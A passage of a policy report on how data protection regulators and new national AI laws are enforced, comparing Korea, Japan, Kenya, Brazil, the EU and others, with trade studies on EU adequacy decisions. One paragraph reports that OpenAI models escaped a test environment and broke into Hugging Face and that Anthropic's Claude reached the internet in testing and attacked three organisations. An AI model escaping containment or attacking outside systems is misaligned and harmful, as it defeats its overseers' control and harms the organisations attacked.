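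Japan's lenient approach may suit many of its cases. The minister responsible said many of the breaches were hospitals and pharmacies handing documents to the wrong person, or companies misdirecting items such as credit cards. A letter is a sensible response to such mistakes, but a weak one to a company that profits from selling data, because the company can stop when an order arrives and keep what it has already earned. The regulator has proposed surcharges for some serious violations, which would close that gap, and its annual report of July 2026 described progress towards amending the law.

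### Kenya and Brazil

The annual report of Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC), included in the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner*, gives two sets of figures. The text reports 53 enforcement notices and seven penalty notices for the year to June 2025, but a table a few pages later reports 16 and 20. Seven is the more plausible number of penalty notices for the year, because the 20 is probably the total since ODPC began work. ODPC's *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025), submitted to an international association of privacy authorities, gives 19 penalty notices from its foundation to 31 May 2025, and allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) gives a total of 20 in January 2026.

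These totals also show that the regulator began ruling on complaints faster and almost stopped fining. Between the end of May 2025 and late January 2026, it received another 1,450 complaints and made another 110 determinations (formal rulings on complaints), compared with 101 in the whole year to June 2025. It issued another 22 enforcement notices but only one more penalty notice, while officials were finishing their technical talks with the EU.

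One possible reason is that Kenya's data regulator had shifted its attention to compensation. By January 2026 it had ordered organisations to compensate 184 people, nine times the number of penalties. Another is that its penalties are too small to be worth much effort. The maximum is KSh 5 million, about $39,000, and a company with a low turnover pays less.

Brazil's regulator, the Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD), concluded three sanction cases in 2023, six in 2024 and none in 2025. ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026) records that the average case took 474 days in 2023 and 609 days in 2024, against a benchmark of 288. Only one of the concluded cases ended in a fine on a private company, of R$14,400, or about $3,000. *ANPD*, by the Brazilian law firm TozziniFreire, notes that observers considered the amount low. The regulator mostly uses warnings and orders to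 correct a practice. Brazil's adequacy decision came a few weeks after the end of 2025, a year in which the ANPD sanctioned no one.

The ANPD also took actions that don't show up in a count of sanctions. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI models, and it lifted the ban the next month after Meta agreed to tell users more and let them object. The order was binding and probably affected more people than most European fines, but it isn't in any list of concluded sanctions because it was a preventive measure. The agency also completed 84 supervisory actions under its plan for 2024 and 2025, including 27 on facial recognition. Lefosse, another Brazilian law firm, found that by November 2025 the agency had opened three times as many supervisory cases as in all of 2024.

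### Motive, capacity and domestic pressure

These records offer a rough test of three explanations for weak enforcement: the government wants only foreign approval, the regulator lacks staff and money, or voters at home aren't pressing for enforcement.

Motive explains little of the variation between these six countries. Japan and South Korea both shaped their rules to please the EU, but only South Korea fines heavily. South Africa has no adequacy decision to protect, yet its regulator has fined two government departments. Under Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier's model, a country's effort should peak just before it receives its reward. In Kenya, fines nearly stopped at that stage, although rulings on complaints rose. Britain fits the model less well than it appears to. Its best year for fines in some time was also the year the Commission renewed its decisions, but the attack on Capita took place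 in 2023, so that investigation must have started well before the renewal talks.

Brazil's case is evidence about the EU's motive as well as Brazil's. The European Commission judged Brazil's regulator effective even though it had no recent record of penalties. Other governments that want an EU adequacy decision can conclude that laws, independence and activity will be enough. This weakens the incentive to punish companies, but it does not prove that Brazil's government held back. Brazil gave the regulator more independence and 200 permanent posts, first by emergency decree in September 2025 and then by a law in February 2026.

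The evidence that weak enforcement is due to a lack of resources is strongest in Kenya. Its regulator has a budget of KSh 860.3 million, or about 12 US cents per person, while the UK's ICO spends about $2. The Kenyan regulator spent its whole allocation and complained that the treasury released money late. Its awareness campaign reached only 22 of the 47 counties because funds ran short. Its strategic plan for 2025 to 2029 would cost KSh 12.6 billion, according to The Standard's *Data protection office launches Sh12.6 billion privacy plan*. That is nearly three times the present budget for each of the five years. *Form Over Substance*, a student essay by Hertz, argues that weak enforcement in poorer countries reflects a shortage of money and that governments there are trying.

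The Kenyan regulator's accounts cast some doubt on that argument. It spent KSh 533 million on goods and services and KSh 205 million on staff. It also received an extra KSh 42 million during the year and earmarked it for raising awareness. Goods and services include the rent and running costs of new regional offices, so the split does not prove waste. But a regulator with this budget could have paid for more investigators if it or the treasury had made them a priority. Kenya also issued as many fines per person as Britain with about a seventeenth of the money.

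Other countries show that headcount is a poor guide to enforcement. MLex's *South Korea regulator creates privacy-incident prevention unit, expands investigator ranks* (2025) reports that South Korea had about 31 investigators for four years. They handled 227 cases in 2025, about seven each. Brazil's regulator, the ANPD, grew from 50 staff in 2021 to 157 in 2025, according to one of its presentations, while the number of sanctions it concluded went from three to six to none. Most of its staff are on loan from other public bodies, and 27.6% left or changed in 2025. New staff who may soon leave are little help on a case that lasts twenty months. The agency also took on a new law protecting children online in September 2025.

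Brazil's planned hiring will help test whether a lack of capacity explains why its agency has concluded so few cases. The agency expects 213 temporary staff on contracts of up to five years, in addition to the 200 permanent specialists. If a lack of stable staff was the problem, concluded cases should rise within two or three years. If they stay near zero, unwillingness becomes the more likely cause.

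The best evidence for domestic pressure comes from South Korea. The Financial News (2026) reported that the regulator had presented a plan that included fines of up to 10% of total sales. The plan followed major leaks at the retailer Coupang, the telecoms company KT and a matchmaking agency, and came as public concern grew. The higher maximum took effect on 11 September 2026 and applies to large leaks that a company caused deliberately or through gross negligence. It is more than twice the GDPR's 4%, so it cannot be explained as a minimum concession to Brussels. The change in the law is also better evidence of what politicians thought voters wanted than the SK Telecom fine, which was large partly because the company is large.

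Domestic pressure does not always lead to fines. Japan had 43 times as many breach reports as South Korea in its latest year, but its public seems to have accepted guidance as the normal response. In South Africa, about a tenth of last year's complaints concerned direct marketing. The regulator has sent two such cases, against the insurer OUTsurance and the mobile operator MTN, to its enforcement committee. The marketing industry disputes that the rules cover telephone calls, and the courts may have to decide.

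The regulators' legal powers explain at least as much as any of the three factors. Japan's regulator cannot issue fines, South Africa's cannot fine an organisation that obeys a notice, Brazil's cannot fine public bodies, and Argentina's maximum fine is almost worthless. Parliaments chose these limits, so they may also reflect motive. A government that wanted a harmless law could write one with tiny penalties, and its enforcement record would look poor however hard the regulator worked. But Argentina's parliament did not plan for the peso to collapse, and Japan's preference for guidance is much older than its adequacy decision. Six countries are too few to separate these causes.

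### Unpaid fines, cases against the state and quiet compliance

Regulators do not always collect the fines they announce. The South African regulator has announced R10.7 million in fines, of which the Electoral Commission and Lancet Laboratories have each paid R100,000, together less than 2%. In December 2025 the High Court set aside the R5 million fine on the education department, along with the enforcement notice, and the regulator is seeking to appeal. The justice department is contesting its own R5 million fine. The municipality of Blouberg, which had left a staff member's personal information on its website, had its fine halved to R250,000. The regulator had needed a court to turn that fine into an enforceable order (Information Regulator, 2026).

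Judges sometimes overturn fines because the regulator was wrong. The education case is about whether publishing pupils' examination numbers beside their results breaks the law, and reasonable lawyers disagree. A cancelled fine of this kind is as much evidence that the courts work as that enforcement is weak.

Britain has the same problem on a larger scale. The ICO issued £33.8 million in fines under data protection and marketing rules in 2025/26, of which £18.3 million was still under appeal in July (MLex's *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026* (2026)). In a committee paper, the ICO (2026) identifies the share of fines it does not expect to collect as the key judgement in its accounts. Kenya's regulator received KSh 754,454 (about $5,800) from fines and penalties in the year to June 2025, which is less than a sixth of one maximum fine and about 1% of what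 it collected in registration fees.

Totals also don't show whether the regulator fined public bodies, which is the harder test of its independence. South Africa does best on this measure. Four of its five fines were against public bodies, and the Information Regulator's *Enforcement Notices* page includes a notice to the head of the national police. In South Korea, 77 of the 227 cases in 2025 involved public bodies. MLex's *South Korea's state childcare, adoption agency fined $641,000 for data breaches* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Korean regulator fined the agency KRW 885 million (about $641,000) for leaks that included adopted children's records. This partly answers the doubt about whether a regulator under the prime minister would act against the government, although a childcare agency is easier to act against than the police or the intelligence service.

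Totals of fines leave out some of the measures regulators take. Brazil's law does not allow fines on public bodies, so its regulator can only warn them or order them to change. TozziniFreire's *Progress on ANPD's enforcement agenda over eight years of LGPD* reports that the agency has still concentrated on public bodies, partly because government auditors had found some without the data protection officer that the law requires. Kenya's regulator inspected 31 public bodies and 15 private ones in the year to June 2025, short of the 20 private inspections it had planned, because some companies could not afford the accredited auditors who carry them out. After serious breaches in several departments, Britain's regulator signed a memorandum with central government in January 2026 that sets standards for training and annual reporting.

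Fine totals miss organisations that comply without being fined. Under South Africa's notice-first system, a successful enforcement notice doesn't appear in them. Juta's *Data Privacy Roundup* (2026), a legal publisher's newsletter, tells companies that what follows the regulator's intervention is often a bigger risk than the original breach, which is how such a system should work. The ICO closed 91% of breach reports with informal advice in 2025/26 and argues that its aim is to change behaviour. Whether the advice does so is hard to check, since the figures would be the same if organisations read it and ignored it.

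South Korea's regulator checks whether its orders have had any effect. MLex's *South Korea privacy regulator says follow-up checks show 95% implementation rate* (2026) describes a review of 222 orders and recommendations to 93 organisations, all with deadlines in the second half of 2025. The regulator confirmed 211 of them as implemented. That count was generous, because it included organisations that had only submitted a plan, and the regulator was still monitoring SK Telecom. But these follow-up checks are better evidence of enforcement than the size of a fine. The equivalent figure for Kenya's 184 compensation orders would be the number of complainants who received their money, which the Kenyan regulator's published totals do not include.

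## National AI laws in their first years

South Korea's data protection regulator issued 165 fines in 2025. The ministry in charge of the country's AI law had announced no fines by early December 2026, more than ten months after the law took effect. The government had said in advance that it would normally neither investigate nor fine anyone in the first year, so the lack of announced fines could reflect either a cautious start or a symbolic law that the government does not intend to enforce.

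Few other governments have imposed binding rules on AI developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, none of them home to a company at the frontier of AI development. Only 22% of the provisions it found on general-purpose AI were in binding law. General-purpose AI means models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. South Korea was the only country that had independently imposed binding duties on model developers. France and Germany have such duties under EU law.

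### South Korea's AI Basic Act

The Korean parliament passed the Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers companies that develop AI or use it in their products, including foreign companies whose systems affect people or markets in Korea. The duties depend on the kind of AI, as the law firm Cooley explains.

| Kind of AI | What it covers | Main duties | Is a first breach finable? |
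| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generative | Systems that produce text, images, sound or video | Tell users in advance; label the output, clearly if it could pass for real | Yes, for failing to tell users |
| High-impact | Systems that significantly affect life, safety or basic rights, for example in health care, energy or hiring | Tell users in advance; explain results; keep a human in control; protect users; keep records | Only for failing to tell users |
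| High-performance | Systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that meet two further conditions | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life; report to the ministry | No |

The 10²⁶ figure counts all the arithmetic operations used to train a model. A company using 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach this Korean threshold in about 116 days and the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in less than twelve. The EU presumes that a model above its threshold carries systemic risk, though the developer can argue otherwise. Korea's duties for models above its threshold apply only if the model also uses state-of-the-art technology and could broadly affect fundamental rights. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face the EU's strictest duties for such models but not these Korean ones.

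The Act's safety duties for the most powerful models apply from a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. According to the published estimates that Schwab and colleagues used, no developer based in Korea had trained a model with that many operations by July 2026. If those estimates are right, the duties apply only to foreign companies, most of them American.

Few breaches of South Korea's AI Basic Act carry a fine. Cooley lists three: failing to tell users about the AI, failing to appoint a Korean representative where the Act requires one, and defying a corrective order or refusing an inspection. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), a critique for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, counts four cases, including leaks by members of the government's AI committee. Under either list, a company that screens job applicants with no human oversight breaks the law but cannot be fined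 until it defies a ministry order to change. South Africa's data protection law works in much the same way.

South Korea's AI law caps fines at 30 million won, or about $20,000. For a foreign company with yearly revenue of 1 trillion won, one of the thresholds for having to appoint a Korean representative, that is 0.003% of revenue. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model 3% of revenue, a thousand times that share. Korea's data regulator fined SK Telecom about 4,500 times the AI law's maximum for a single data leak. The ministry can also suspend an AI service that threatens safety, which might cost a large company far more than a fine. But a company that ignores the suspension risks a fine of at most 30 million won under the law.

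South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT has postponed most of its enforcement as well. The US Commerce Department's guide for exporters, *South Korea AI Basic Act*, describes a grace period of at least a year, in which the ministry will generally defer both fines and fact-finding investigations, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations. Deferring investigations matters more than deferring fines, because inspectors who visit companies without fining them still learn who complies and can choose later cases accordingly. Without visits, the ministry will learn about compliance during the grace period mainly from the questions companies choose to ask it.

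### What happened in 2026

Companies had sent the ministry's help desk 461 online enquiries by late September, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026), a report in a Korean technology newspaper. Of these, 212 were about the duties to notify users and label content, and 117 were about whether a system counted as high-impact.

Some of the confusion comes from the ministry's guidelines. They let companies mark AI-generated content invisibly, with data that only machines can read, but companies that do so must still state in text or speech that AI made the content. A bill in parliament would divide the labelling duty between model developers, who can build in such marks, and companies that only use the models.

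Unclear rules are a reason to delay enforcement, but companies can use the same argument again next year. On 8 December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, said that it had asked the government to extend the grace period, which ends in January 2027. It argued that the ministry had still not settled the detailed standards, including those for high-impact AI, according to 김 (2026), in *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다*. The government had not announced a decision.

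The same article cites a survey of 101 start-ups, in which only 2% had a compliance plan and were preparing to carry it out. Lee and others conclude from this that 98% were not ready. The survey dates from December 2025, before the Act took effect, so it cannot show how many companies got ready during the grace period. Start-ups that want more time also have a reason to describe themselves as unprepared.

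Since 21 July 2026, Parliament's first changes to the Act have required public bodies to give AI products priority consideration and the government to support people at a disadvantage in using AI, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). The changes did not strengthen the Act's penalties.

Other Korean laws punish some of the same harms more severely. In January 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok could turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. Lee points out that the AI Basic Act would only have required a watermark on such images, with a fine of up to 30 million won for omitting it. Under a separate law on sexual violence, making sexual deepfakes for distribution is punishable by up to five years in prison. The data protection regulator has also investigated the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Counting only cases under the AI Basic Act would therefore understate what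 Korean authorities do about AI.

### Japan, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Peru

Four other countries have passed national AI laws that differ from South Korea's mainly in the consequences for companies that ignore them. The table compares these laws with those of South Korea and the EU.

| Law | Stated purpose | Responsible body | Penalties | Recorded enforcement by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
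| South Korea, in force January 2026 | Develop AI and establish trust in it | Ministry of Science and ICT | Up to KRW 30m | None; grace period until at least January 2027 |
| Japan, in force 2025 | Promote AI research, development and use | AI Strategy Headquarters, under the prime minister | None for private companies | No penalties to impose |
| Vietnam, in force March 2026 | Develop AI while managing its risks | Ministry of Science and Technology | Fines, with the amounts left to the government | None |
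| Kazakhstan, in force January 2026 | Develop AI and regulate its use by risk | Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development | Small administrative fines | None |
| Peru, passed 2023 | Promote AI for economic and social development | Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation | None in the AI law; a separate criminal statute covers some uses of AI | None |
| EU, in force in stages since 2025 | Protect safety and rights within a single market | AI Office and national authorities | For general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic |

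Japan's AI Promotion Act relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*), so it will produce no fines however diligently the government works. Companies may still comply. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", but this comes from one interview, and outsiders have trouble telling whether companies follow such guidance. The government can also exert pressure as a customer. Under a 2026 guideline, suppliers of generative AI to the state have to pass checks before release and again after a major change to the model.

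Vietnam and Kazakhstan both sort AI systems by risk, as the EU does, and place the heaviest duties on the riskiest systems. Under Vietnam's law, companies whose systems were already in use have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health care, education and finance, which partly explains the lack of cases there. Kazakhstan's law bans some uses outright, such as manipulating people's behaviour, and requires labels on AI-generated content. The government had created a ministry for AI a few months earlier and declared 2026 a year of digitalisation and AI, which suggests that it cared at least as much about promoting AI as controlling it.

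Peru's AI law consists mostly of principles. The only binding Peruvian rules on general-purpose AI that Schwab and colleagues found were in a criminal statute, which can be enforced only if someone notices a crime and reports it. They found the same weakness elsewhere, especially in absolute bans. Of the 39 absolute bans in their sample, 27 specified no way of detecting a breach, while conditional bans more often had a supervisor.

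### Ambition on paper and the size of the industry

Schwab and colleagues propose that countries with less at stake in the AI industry write more demanding rules. Their examples are Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil, which have all drafted comprehensive AI bills. Kenya's and Nigeria's bills would put some of the most demanding duties in the sample on developers. Japan, which has a much larger technology sector, has no binding rules on general-purpose AI.

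Walter's account of bank regulation in East Asia suggests a reason. A rule meets most resistance when it hurts a few powerful companies, and a government with no large AI developers in its country can impose strict duties without hurting any. Canada is an opposite case that also fits this explanation. An expert there told Schwab and colleagues that the government preferred to regulate sector by sector because its priority was to commercialise AI.

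The pattern is much weaker in laws that parliaments have passed. None of the bills in Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil or Chile had become law by the end of July 2026. Brazil's had been before the legislature for more than three years. Two Chilean experts did not expect their country's bill to advance in its present form after universities, companies and campaign groups all opposed it at public hearings, even though Chile has no AI giant.

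South Korea clearly contradicts the pattern because it has both a large technology industry and binding duties on developers. Britain's twelve binding provisions are all in two laws about online safety and crime, and none places a duty on a model developer. Brazil has eighteen binding provisions, second only to the EU's 26, on matters such as courts and election material.

The evidence is also limited because Schwab and colleagues chose the jurisdictions deliberately and ranked them by a score that combines economic weight, defence, resources and computing power, diplomacy, democracy and participation in AI governance. France came first with 8.15 and Kenya last with 3.42. The score measures general standing, so a country with few AI companies can rank high. The safest conclusion is that governments without an AI industry draft ambitious AI laws but seldom enact them.

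Even if these countries enacted their bills, many would lack an enforcer. Schwab and colleagues identified 31 public bodies created specifically for AI, of which only four have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates and a Kenyan commissioner's office that exists only in the bill. Kenya's data protection regulator already complains that the treasury funds it late and inadequately, and a second regulator would compete for the same money.

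Deasey-Weinstein argues in *When the framework doesn't fit* that many small countries should not try to build their own AI framework. She leads AI policy work for the Cayman Islands, which have 89,000 people and no dedicated AI regulator, and wants the financial regulator and the ombudsman to oversee AI there. Schwab and colleagues found some support for this approach. Financial supervisors issued guidance in five jurisdictions, and in four of them it carried weight because the banks already answered to the supervisor. But a bank supervisor has authority only over banks, so it could not act on a faulty model in a hospital.

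### The EU's own delays

The EU wrote its AI Act for its own market, not to gain access to others. It has still struggled to apply the law on time, which matters when judging how other countries enforce theirs.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or borrowers, were due to apply in August 2026. On 7 May, the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. A later regulation put a revised schedule into law. According to Deasey-Weinstein, only 8 of the 27 member states had by then named the single contact point the Act requires, although the EU had set aside roughly €1 billion for implementing and enforcing it.

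The rules for general-purpose models have advanced further. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The EU therefore also had a one-year grace period, but unlike Korea's, it had an end date fixed in law that a ministry could not extend by itself.

The first test came almost at once, when OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) both described this as an investigation, but a Commission spokesperson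 told Bloomberg in December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report of 4 December, which Reuters also carried, that the Commission might open formal proceedings in December or January. The companies' best defence may be the Act's exemption for research, because both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts had questioned that reading in October.

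Even so, the Commission has done more in four months with these powers than Korea's ministry has in its first ten. It asked two of the most prominent companies in the field about specific events, partly because both had published accounts of what went wrong. Nobody has yet tested whether the AI Office would discover an incident that a developer had kept quiet. The Act requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days, so it is hard to prove that a report was late.

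### Whether these are market-access rules

Korea, Japan, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Peru have AI laws, but no foreign benefit clearly depends on them, and the EU issues no adequacy decisions for AI. In *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, Okoro and Radeljić (2026) studied how the Act affects companies in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. They describe a European lender that relies on a credit score calculated in Lagos or Nairobi. The African company may need its own evidence about data quality, testing and human oversight to get that business. A national AI law would not supply that evidence, although it might get the company used to collecting it.

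Korean industry also seems to see the benefit as modest. When the EU's new powers began in August 2026, industry observers quoted in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수* (이 and 남, 2026) expected little extra effect within Korea, which already had its own law, but thought that companies expanding abroad had to prepare. The Korean Act therefore serves at most as preparation for European rules.

Korean officials gave other reasons for the law. Jie (2026), in *Why South Korea is vying to be first to regulate AI*, reports that the government wanted to join the United States and China as one of the world's three leading AI powers and to shape global norms by moving early. The EU had passed its Act first, but Korea could be first to have a comprehensive law fully in force. This ambition explains the timing well. The ministry had promised a draft of the detailed rules by June 2025 but published it in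 September, and one lawmaker proposed waiting until 2029. The government still kept to the January 2026 start date, and Lim Mun-yeong, vice chairman of the president's AI council, said "We can't delay indefinitely".

A government that wants to be first gets the credit when the law takes effect, and later fines add little to it. The grace period let Korea bring its law into force on schedule while sparing companies the cost. This resembles the pattern Meyer and Rowan describe, in which organisations adopt a structure for the standing it brings. Some Korean civic groups gave Jie a similar warning, that without independent oversight or meaningful penalties the law could become more symbolic than substantive.

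Industrial promotion explains the light penalties at least as well. According to Lee, lawmakers boast that 80% to 90% of the Act is about promoting industry. The Act obliges the state to support research, data centres and small businesses, and the ministry that would issue the fines also promotes the industry. Lawmakers had a reason to exaggerate the percentage for a business audience, but the amendments of July 2026 also suggest a focus on promotion.

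Investors' confidence is the only foreign benefit that might apply here, and it seems to reward countries for not enforcing their laws. An Amazon Web Services executive praised Kenya's new data protection law in 2019. In October 2026 the company held up the first year of Korea's AI Basic Act as a reference for other countries, noting that the government had put guidance ahead of punishment, according to 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*. A Paris company that sends its customers' files to Seoul has some reason to want a strict regulator there, but a company selling AI services in Seoul has much less.

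In the inequality used earlier, L, the loss a government suffers when outsiders discover that it neglects enforcement, is close to zero for these AI laws, since no foreign government has promised anything it could take back. Enforcement is therefore worthwhile only if D, its benefit at home, is greater than its cost, c. In Korea D is not negligible, because Telegram users made sexual deepfakes, mostly of underage girls, in 2024, and false images spread during the 2025 presidential election. The ministry's exceptions to the grace period cover the kind of serious harm that makes headlines, so a domestic scandal is more likely than a foreign reviewer to lead to the first case.

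Fear of the United States could raise c. The Trump administration has used tariffs to extract promises about digital rules from several trading partners, and Korea's strictest AI duties fall on American developers. The dates only partly support this explanation. The Korean parliament passed the Act, with its low ceiling on fines, in December 2024, before President Trump returned to office. In September 2025 the ministry mentioned a possible grace period, which it set at a year or more in a draft of 12 November. That same week, Seoul and Washington published a joint statement in which Korea promised that its digital laws would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them.

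The statement does not mention the AI Basic Act, and Lee attributes the grace period to requests from Korean business and to the EU's delays. American pressure may have made the government more willing to grant those requests. The US Commerce Department's guide does not criticize the Act, but calls it flexible and repeats the ministry's phrase "minimum regulation". If fear of retaliation affects enforcement, the effect should appear once the ministry has to decide whether to fine an American company.

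Unfinished rules could also explain the delay. Chayes and Chayes argue that governments often fall short because the rules are unclear, and the help desk's figures show that Korea's were unclear. The EU, which passed its law for domestic reasons, postponed its high-risk rules partly because its own institutions had fallen behind. Delay in the first years of a complicated law is therefore poor evidence that a government passed it for show.

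At this stage, a law's design is better evidence than its enforcement record, because a government chooses the design before it knows which companies will break the rules. Korea set a maximum fine that a large company can ignore, attached no direct fine to most duties, and gave enforcement to a ministry that also promotes the industry. Those choices will still limit the ministry after the grace period ends.

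The number of cases in the first year is much less informative. Korea's data protection regulator also started slowly, and nobody could have predicted the fine on SK Telecom from its first year. The AI ministry could likewise increase its inspections and orders over time, but it cannot impose fines on that scale without a change in the law.

The government's decision on the grace period will distinguish between some of these explanations. If the ministry finishes its standards and then begins inspecting companies in 2027, unclear rules were probably the main obstacle. If it finishes them and extends the grace period anyway, unclear rules were not the main obstacle, and the ministry is more likely to be promoting the industry or afraid of US tariffs. The first companies it orders to change would then help show which, since a ministry protecting local industry would start with foreign companies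 and one afraid of tariffs would avoid American ones.

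## What cross-country statistics show about promises made for trade or standing

The national AI laws are too new for statistical study, but the EU has issued adequacy decisions since 2000, and economists have estimated their value. The size of the benefit matters for enforcement because a government that gained little from EU approval would lose little if the EU withdrew it.

### Whether EU approval increases trade

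*Digital Trade, Data Protection and the EU Adequacy Club* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2025) studies the fourteen adequacy decisions that the EU adopted between 2000 and 2020. It uses a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the obstacles between them. The model compares trade between the same two countries over time. It removes the effects of anything that changed all of a country's exports or imports in a given year, such as a recession or a new privacy law, and any steady trend in trade between the pair. If digital trade then rises above its trend after an adequacy decision, the paper attributes the rise to the decision.

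*Digital trade, data protection and the EU adequacy club* (Economica, 2026) puts the gain in digital trade with the EU at 7% to 9%, relative to non-digital trade. An earlier draft, *Digital Trade, Data Protection and EU Adequacy Decisions* (2023), gave a range of 6% to 14%, and ITIF cites the same upper figure against the EU. The separate estimates in the table come from the 2025 manuscript and have been converted to percentages. The narrow definition of digital trade covers publishing, broadcasting, telecoms, IT services and electronics. The broad one adds sectors such as finance, business services, health and pharmaceuticals.

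| Comparison | Other approved countries' trade with the EU | US trade with the EU | US trade with other approved countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital trade over time, narrow definition | 2%, not significant | 8% | 8% |
| Digital trade over time, broad definition | 0.2%, not significant | 10% | 7% |
| Digital against non-digital trade, narrow definition | 9% | 8%, weakly significant | 9% |
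| Digital against non-digital trade, broad definition | 3%, not significant | -1%, not significant | 7%, weakly significant |

For countries other than the United States, only one of the four estimates is clearly positive, meaning that chance would be unlikely to produce it if the true effect were zero. That estimate held up when the economists replaced their list of digital sectors with three measures of how much each industry depends on data, and a test for a rise in trade four years before approval found none.

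The estimate is based on only six countries with decisions: Argentina, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and Switzerland. Japan contributes only two years of data. The trade data omit Uruguay and five very small jurisdictions, including Guernsey and Andorra, and end before South Korea, the United Kingdom and Brazil obtained their decisions.

Ferracane and colleagues also looked at three countries individually. They compared each with an artificial twin, a weighted mix of unapproved countries whose trade had followed a similar path before the decision. Argentina's total digital trade was no higher than its twin's, though trade moved away from the United States and towards other approved countries. New Zealand's total was slightly higher than its twin's. Israel's was clearly higher, but its twin came from a pool of English-speaking countries, and probably no mix of them has a technology industry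 like Israel's.

The estimate for adequacy may be too high. The same study found that trade agreements with binding data protection provisions were associated with about 39% more digital trade, relative to other trade, which is more than four times the estimate for adequacy. A privacy clause is unlikely to have so large an effect. Governments probably sign modern digital chapters with partners whose digital business is already growing, and adequacy decisions may follow a similar pattern. The Commission's criteria include the overall political relationship with a country. Ferracane and colleagues think this makes the decisions less dependent on trade lobbying, but a country on good terms with the EU may also be expanding its digital business there for other reasons.

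If the 8% estimate is right, a country that sells the EU $500 million of digital goods and services a year would gain about $40 million in annual sales, roughly six times the budget of Kenya's data protection regulator. But exporters receive that money and the treasury receives only the tax on it, so a finance ministry may still see enforcement as a cost.

Ferracane and colleagues mention that American digital exports fell after the loss of Safe Harbor in 2015 and recovered once Privacy Shield replaced it the next year. A single episode is thin evidence, but it suggests that losing approval hurts trade. These estimates don't account for enforcement, however. The model includes only whether a decision is in place, so a country with an idle regulator counts the same as one with a busy regulator.

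Governments also hope that such laws will attract investment, including data centres. *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) compares the dates of laws restricting transfers of personal data with data-centre openings in 158 countries. In most countries the laws made no difference. In what the study calls downstream economies, about a third more data centres opened after a country tightened its rules to the level of the GDPR. Openings of cryptocurrency data centres, which such laws don't affect, stayed the same, so a general building boom is an unlikely explanation. The result gives some support to the expectation that a European-style law will attract companies such as Amazon, but a company may build locally because exporting the data has become harder, whether or not it trusts the regulator.

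### How privacy laws spread

If market access motivates countries to pass privacy laws, those that depend heavily on trade with the EU should pass them sooner. No published study appears to test this directly. The closest is *Dynamic Diffusion* (Bradford, Chilton and Linos, 2022), which studies competition law. It codes 36 provisions of national competition laws from 1958 to 2010 and measures whether each country's law later moved towards the EU's or away from it. Continued movement towards the EU was very common. It was stronger in countries with larger economies and weaker in those further from Europe. Economic size and distance also predict trade.

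Bradford and colleagues expect the pattern to hold for privacy, but they acknowledge that large economies also have better bureaucracies and that officials in nearby countries meet their EU counterparts more often. Size and distance therefore reflect more than trade. The coding also covers only the text of laws, so a law can count as following the EU's for decades without anyone applying it.

One prediction from this research would help identify market-access rules. A law that outsiders imposed through an aid package or political deal may stagnate after adoption because no domestic group forms to defend and revise it. Japan and South Korea have both amended their privacy laws since the EU approved them. Argentina's data protection act, whose maximum fine is nearly worthless, fits the prediction better.

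*The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws* (McNicholas and Crum, 2024) compares the wording of 148 data protection laws. It scores each pair of laws between 0, for identical texts, and 1, for texts with no phrases in common. India's Companies Act of 1956, which borrowed heavily from a British act, scores 0.147 against that act. The average pair of data protection laws scores 0.386, which makes them more alike than the gaming compacts (0.422) or bills of rights (0.604) used for comparison. Near-copies are rare, with only 1.4% of pairs scoring below 0.2. Laws resemble those of neighbouring countries more than they resemble the GDPR.

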